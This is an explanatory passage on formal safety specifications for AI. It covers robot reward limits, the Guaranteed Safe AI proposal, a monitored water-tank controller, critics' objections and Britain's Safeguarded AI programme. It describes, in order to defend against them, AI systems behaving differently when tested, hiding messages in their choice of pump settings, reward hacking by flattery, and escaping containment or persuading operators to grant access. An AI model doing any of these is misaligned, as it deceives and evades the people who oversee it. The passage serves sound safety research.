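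A simpler combination is a hard limit that cancels the judge's score when broken, as a failed Lean check did in the reward for readable proofs. Luo and colleagues required that no other object move, but this failed on the drawers because successful attempts also nudged the neighboring drawers slightly and lost their reward. A small tolerance might have helped, but somebody would have had to choose its size. If the limit is too strict, almost every early attempt gets zero reward and the robot learns nothing.

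Force is a more natural candidate for a hard limit, since a camera cannot measure it. For the arm that scratches an itch, the reward could be

reward = *g* · *j*,

where *g* is 1 if the force never exceeds a safe limit and 0 if it does, and *j* is a learned judge's score for how gentle and natural the movement looks. Such a reward only discourages the robot from pressing too hard. To protect a real patient, engineers would also build the limit into the software that drives the motors, so that the arm stops whatever it has learned. Li, Luo and colleagues report a simulated comparison that supports putting such limits outside the learned part. A system with explicit safety rules around its controller left obstacles undisturbed in 91.9% of attempts, compared with 17.1% for a learned controller on its own.

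The two kinds of reward can also be used in sequence. In one method from Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a language model writes reward programs, as in Eureka, and robots train on them. A vision-language model then looks at images of the trained robots, along with some values from the simulator, and decides which program to keep. This method came second among all the methods across 21 tasks, without ever using the benchmark's own score. The top method differed only in using the benchmark's reward to choose the program. Because the vision-language model compares about 40 trained robots per search instead of scoring every attempt, robots have much less opportunity to learn to exploit its mistakes.

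Rating robots from video works best where success is easy to see. The raters' judgments of whether a robot had done its task had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark for simple arm movements, but only 0.36 for robots that care for patients and 0.26 for humanoids. Video does not show how hard an arm is pressing.

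## The proposal to prove whole AI systems safe

Each specification so far has covered one theorem, one program or one robot task. Some researchers want to prove that an entire AI system is safe, even if it is more capable than the people who use it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out this idea in the most detail. Its 17 authors include the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

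The proposal starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI spent months examining ChatGPT before its release, and users got around its safety measures within a day. Test results also stop being valid when conditions change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate on those roads is probably low, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. A capable AI system might even recognize a test and behave differently during it. The proposal's proponents compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers learned why bridges stand.

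### A model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe system would have three parts besides the AI itself:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model.

The no-crash proofs for 123 software libraries already have this structure. Their world model describes a processor and Linux, their specification is that the program exits normally, and Rocq's kernel is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the world model to roads, hospitals, power grids and sometimes the people in them.

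The strongest guarantee is a proof that the AI never violates the specification in the model. A weaker one is an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The group ranks possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have audited | None needed, because the proof covers every possible world |
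| Specification | Rules in ordinary language that an AI interprets | Logic that uses learned models for human concepts | Everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Tests with a known limit on what they have missed | A proof short enough for people to read |

The intermediate specification includes a learned classifier that determines whether a word such as "injured" applies, much as a robot's labelling function does for "wet".

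### A tank that stays within its limits

A small example shows what such a guarantee involves. Suppose an AI system runs the pump that fills a town's water tank and tries to pump when electricity is cheap. The water must always be between 1 and 9 meters deep. The world model is one line:

depth next minute = depth now + *u* − *d*

The AI chooses *u*, the amount pumped, from 0 to 0.3 meters of depth. The town's demand *d* can be anything from 0 to 0.2. The model allows every demand up to the most that the outlet pipe can carry, without predicting when people will use water. This includes patterns that would never occur, such as full demand all night, so the model is called an over-approximation. A proof has to cover everything the model allows, so it also covers whatever the real town does within those limits.

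Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes a design with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. For the tank, the main controller is the AI. The monitor is a short program that accepts the AI's choice only if the tank stays within its limits whatever the town does:

depth + *u* − 0.2 ≥ 1 and depth + *u* ≤ 9

If the choice fails this check, the backup controller takes over for that minute. It runs the pump at full power if the water is less than 5 meters deep and otherwise turns it off.

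The proof is by induction, as it was for the loop in `Largest`. Suppose the depth is within its limits now. If the monitor accepts the AI's choice, the two inequalities guarantee that the depth stays within its limits for another minute. If the backup controller acts instead and the water is below 5 meters, the water rises by 0.1 to 0.3 meters and ends up between 1.1 and 5.3. If the water is at 5 meters or above, it stays level or falls by up to 0.2 meters, so it ends up between 4.8 and 9. A tank that starts within its limits therefore stays within them forever. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so it would hold even for an AI that was trying to flood the town.

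What engineers can prove depends on the world model. Suppose they want to allow for a burst pipe and raise the model's maximum demand to 0.35 meters per minute. The pump cannot keep up with that demand, so no controller can satisfy the specification forever. But with the pump at full power, the water falls by at most 0.05 meters per minute, so a tank at 5 meters has at least 80 minutes before it reaches the lower limit. The engineers could prove this 80-minute minimum and rely on someone to close a valve in time.

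Alternatively, they could leave the model as it was and estimate how often it is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a system proved safe in the model is really safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million per minute, the guarantee is 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. To guarantee 99% for a year, ε would have to be about one in 52 million per minute. Confirming that rate from experience, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 failure-free years for one tank, or one failure-free year for 300 similar tanks. This is one reason the group suggests approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again.

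### Neural networks too large to verify

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) raises several objections in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test Python programs. He likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Researchers could simplify the task by treating these parameters as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so the conclusions might not apply to the actual model. Bentley's proof of his binary search failed for a similar reason.

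As the tank shows, this objection misses much of the proposal, because the verifier can check what the AI does without examining its parameters. Existing methods can also handle a small neural network that controls a machine directly, because engineers can look for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a Lyapunov function gives every state of the machine a number that falls as the machine runs, just as friction reduces the energy of a swinging pendulum. If such a function exists, the machine must settle down. Ammann wants AI to search for certificates while a small trusted program checks them.

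Hatfield-Dodds has a better objection to the world model. He says the proposal has "just moved it around a bit", meaning that the problem of showing that the AI is safe becomes the problem of showing that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and the public can then dispute those assumptions and the level of risk that the specification allows. This is a real advantage, since an outsider could check an assumption such as the tank's maximum demand. But an explicit assumption can still be wrong, and in many fields nobody knows enough to state one.

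### Biology without complete rules

The group proposes, among other applications, an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a machine makes them and keeps the risk of harm below a set limit. Critics doubt that anyone could build the world model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with an unusually small set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, each far more complicated, and an infection can last for years. Hatfield-Dodds says that a similar proposal for DNA machines would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

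Supporters of the proposal reply that the verifier could check a narrower property. A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone, so a rule could reject any sequence whose proteins might let a virus in. Like the tank model, this rule would err on the safe side, and it would also block some useful gene therapies. But scientists would need to predict which proteins let a virus into a cell, with a known limit on the error, and current predictions come largely from learned models that have no such limit. The rule would also miss some toxins that damage cells from outside. A much simpler rule could reject any sequence on a list of known pathogens. That is easy to check but doesn't cover new pathogens.

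Another objection is that a perfect set of rules is useless if the starting conditions are unknown. A map of about one millionth of a human brain, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes of data. The usual reply is that a guarantee needs limits rather than exact values. The tank's monitor can leave a margin for sensor error, as the program that measured the cup's position did. This works because the error stays the same size, but in a chaotic system small errors grow. If an error doubles at every step, an uncertainty of 1 millimeter becomes about 1 meter after ten steps, and almost any outcome soon falls within the model's limits.

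Dalrymple and colleagues respond that the AI systems that worry them most are the ones that could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be possible only if the world were predictable enough to model. However, a guarantee has to cover every plan, because an attacker can succeed with one that works in one place. The AI's own model of the world might also be impossible for people to read.

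### From the proof to the machine

A proof about software covers only part of what can go wrong with a physical system. Engineers formally verified software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the proof did not cover hardware failures such as a torn parachute or a broken transistor. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission will fail.

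It is also hard to know whether a proof describes the machine you are using. The buyer of a DNA synthesizer would have to confirm that its circuits match the proved design, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the system at all. Supporters suggest cryptographic signatures and hardware that reveals tampering, which would help but don't exist for most machines. Ammann lists this verification problem as unsolved.

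A monitor can catch some of the remaining errors by comparing the model's predictions with sensor readings. If the tank empties faster than the model allows, for instance, the monitor can raise an alarm and hand control to the backup. Even a proved system needs this check, because the proof assumes that the model is correct. However, the monitor may detect a problem only after the damage has begun, and some machines can't simply be switched off. A self-driving car, for example, needs a backup that can bring it safely to a stop.

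### Harm through persuasion

An AI system that doesn't control any machine can also do harm by persuading a person to do something. Suppose a specification forbids a chatbot to give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what happens afterwards, so the world model would have to be very detailed, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. For instance, a doctor who gives a patient bad news causes distress, but few people would want to forbid doctors from giving bad news.

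Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm. Ammann gives the example of comparing what the system does with what would have happened if it had done nothing. One way to write this is

P(bad outcome if the system acts) ≤ P(bad outcome if it does nothing) + *p*,

where *p* is the extra risk that people are willing to accept. For the tank, "bad outcome" can mean a flood, and engineers can estimate both probabilities. For advice to someone who is thinking of leaving their job, there is no agreed list of bad outcomes and no model that gives the probabilities.

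A simpler measure, such as whether users say the advice helped them, could stand in for harm. But this would invite reward hacking, since a system could raise the measure by flattering people.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviors rather than a prediction, as the tank model does for the town. This worked for water because the pipe limits demand, but nobody knows of a similar limit on what a message can lead someone to do. If the model allows every reaction, then every message, even "good morning", has some allowed reaction that is harmful, and the verifier has to reject everything. If the model excludes a reaction, someone has to show that no message could cause it, including messages from an AI more persuasive than any person psychologists have studied.

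Supporters mostly accept this and propose keeping people from talking to the most dangerous systems. The AI would work only on tasks whose answers a program can check, ideally tasks with only one acceptable answer. For example, a correctly specified task of sorting plain numbers has only one output that passes. The AI can then return that output or refuse, which leaves it almost no room to send a hidden message.

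The AI can send more information through its answers when several are acceptable. If the tank's monitor would accept any of four pump settings each minute, the AI could encode 2 bits per minute in its choices, or 2,880 bits per day. That is enough for about 360 characters of text, which an engineer might see in the pump's records. Requiring the cheapest safe setting, with a fixed rule for ties, would prevent this by leaving only one acceptable setting each minute.

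Restricting the system in this way is a good defence for calculations and machine control, but it protects people from persuasion by preventing the system from conversing with them. Teaching, advice and most writing have many acceptable answers and need a human reader. The defence also works only if people choose the restricted system. Hatfield-Dodds points out that someone can ask a supposedly harmless tool which action would be best, then write a short loop that sends its answers to a robot.

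### A specification without people

Some specialists in formal verification question whether people should appear in the main specification. They compare human values to an old and badly documented program, since nobody designed either to be easy to describe. Long specifications also tend to make proofs harder because any two requirements may affect each other, and the number of pairs grows from 45 with ten requirements to 4,950 with 100.

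Their alternative comes from work on compilers. To prove that a C program is correct, engineers normally need a formal description of the C language, which may contain mistakes. If they also verify the compiler and the processor, the final theorem can describe the whole machine's behavior without mentioning C. A mistake in the description of C then either makes the proof fail or does not matter. Similarly, an AI system could have its own model of people. If a proof showed that this model serves some larger goal, nobody would have to trust the model itself.

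The specialists also raise the philosophical question of why the specification should favor individual people over other levels of organization, such as cells and societies.

The engineering point is sound for compilers, because users care about how the machine behaves, not about C. But a safety specification is largely meant to protect people. If it didn't mention them, it would have to protect them indirectly, and it is not clear what goal could do this.

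### What Britain has paid for

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, has committed £59 million to these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in 2027. The original plan was to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would check the work of more powerful systems, and to show that it worked well enough for countries to agree to release such systems only behind gatekeepers. In April 2025, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reported that nine teams were starting work on guarantees for safety-critical uses.

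The plan then changed twice. Dalrymple cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialized AI for the programme. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to software for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

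ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the earlier plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, an assumption that proved false. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised plan of May 2026 that countries had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. Neither reason suggests that guarantees for physical systems are impossible, but the programme will now test the most ambitious part of the proposal much less than first planned.

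The case for starting with software is strong. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) notes that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. That is roughly one line per person per day. AI can now write such proofs far faster. An earlier American programme used seL4 and other verified software in a helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it.

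ARIA has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals set out eight-week cycles, with an independent team attacking the results of each. It also suggested proof checkers as a possible target, weeks before the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed Lean's kernel.

Some work on physical systems continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, modelled those chains mathematically, and is now developing tools with companies. Mathematicians have also worked on languages for describing uncertain systems, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several of their projects as closed by September 2026. ARIA has not yet reported a physical system running under the kind of guarantee the programme set out to demonstrate.

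### Which aims can be specified today

How usable a specification is depends mainly on whether people can define the bad outcome and limit what might cause it:

| Safety aim | Usable specification today? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software has no memory-safety errors | Yes | Errors in the model of the processor or operating system |
| A machine stays within physical limits | Yes, if engineers know the largest disturbance | Broken sensors and events outside the model |
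| An AI agent cannot break out of the software that contains it | Yes, for a defined set of attacks | A person might let it out |
| A DNA synthesizer refuses listed pathogens | Yes | Pathogens that are not on the list |
| A self-driving car avoids collisions | Partly | Other drivers, and errors in recognizing what is on the road |
| A DNA synthesizer refuses everything harmful | No | |
| A chatbot never manipulates or harms its user | No | |
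| An AI system never takes control away from people | No | |

Self-driving cars are in between because engineers can specify the behavior of the whole car without specifying every part. "Never touch a pedestrian" is a clear condition on the positions of the car and the person, even though nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an ordered set of rules for ordinary driving and a smaller set for a backup system to follow when conditions fall outside the model. No controller can rule out every collision if the model allows other drivers to do anything, so the specification must also include assumptions about how they behave.

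Dalrymple and colleagues are most concerned with the last aim in the table. Verified containment is worth having because it would make it harder for an AI system to take control by attacking computers. But it would not stop a system that could talk its operators into giving it more access.
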